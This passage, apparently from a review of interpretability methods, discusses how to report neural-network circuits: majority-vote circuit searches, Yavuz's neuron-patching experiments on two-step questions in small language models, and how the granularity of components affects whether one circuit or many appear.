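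Researchers could instead report the range of circuits that work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. This removes connections that a single search included by chance, but it can also remove real causes. Suppose an OR gate has three inputs and each search keeps one at random. Over many searches, each input appears about a third of the time, so the majority rule discards all three and leaves a circuit that doesn't work. To preserve redundant causes, researchers also need to report the separate circuits, or at least every connection that appeared in any of them.

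*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows what a full report on a small group of neurons could look like. One two-step question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model was asked only for the main character, Simba. This usually changed the model's preferred answer to Simba. The same method worked on most of the other two-step questions in three small models, while doing this to 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

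Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. The smallest subset that produced the Simba change had 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. Among the questions where patching all 12 neurons changed the answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it for 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

These subsets may not have been separate mechanisms, because the neurons' effects were close to additive and different combinations could overcome the right answer's lead. There were two separate subsets for 13 of the 15 questions where that lead was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. (Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.) Yavuz therefore recommends reporting the right answer's original lead along with the sizes of all the subsets that work.

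The report should also specify what counts as a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models and found that circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of a task, but also across tasks, because they contained mostly the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. The same network can therefore appear to have one circuit or many, depending on the size of the components.
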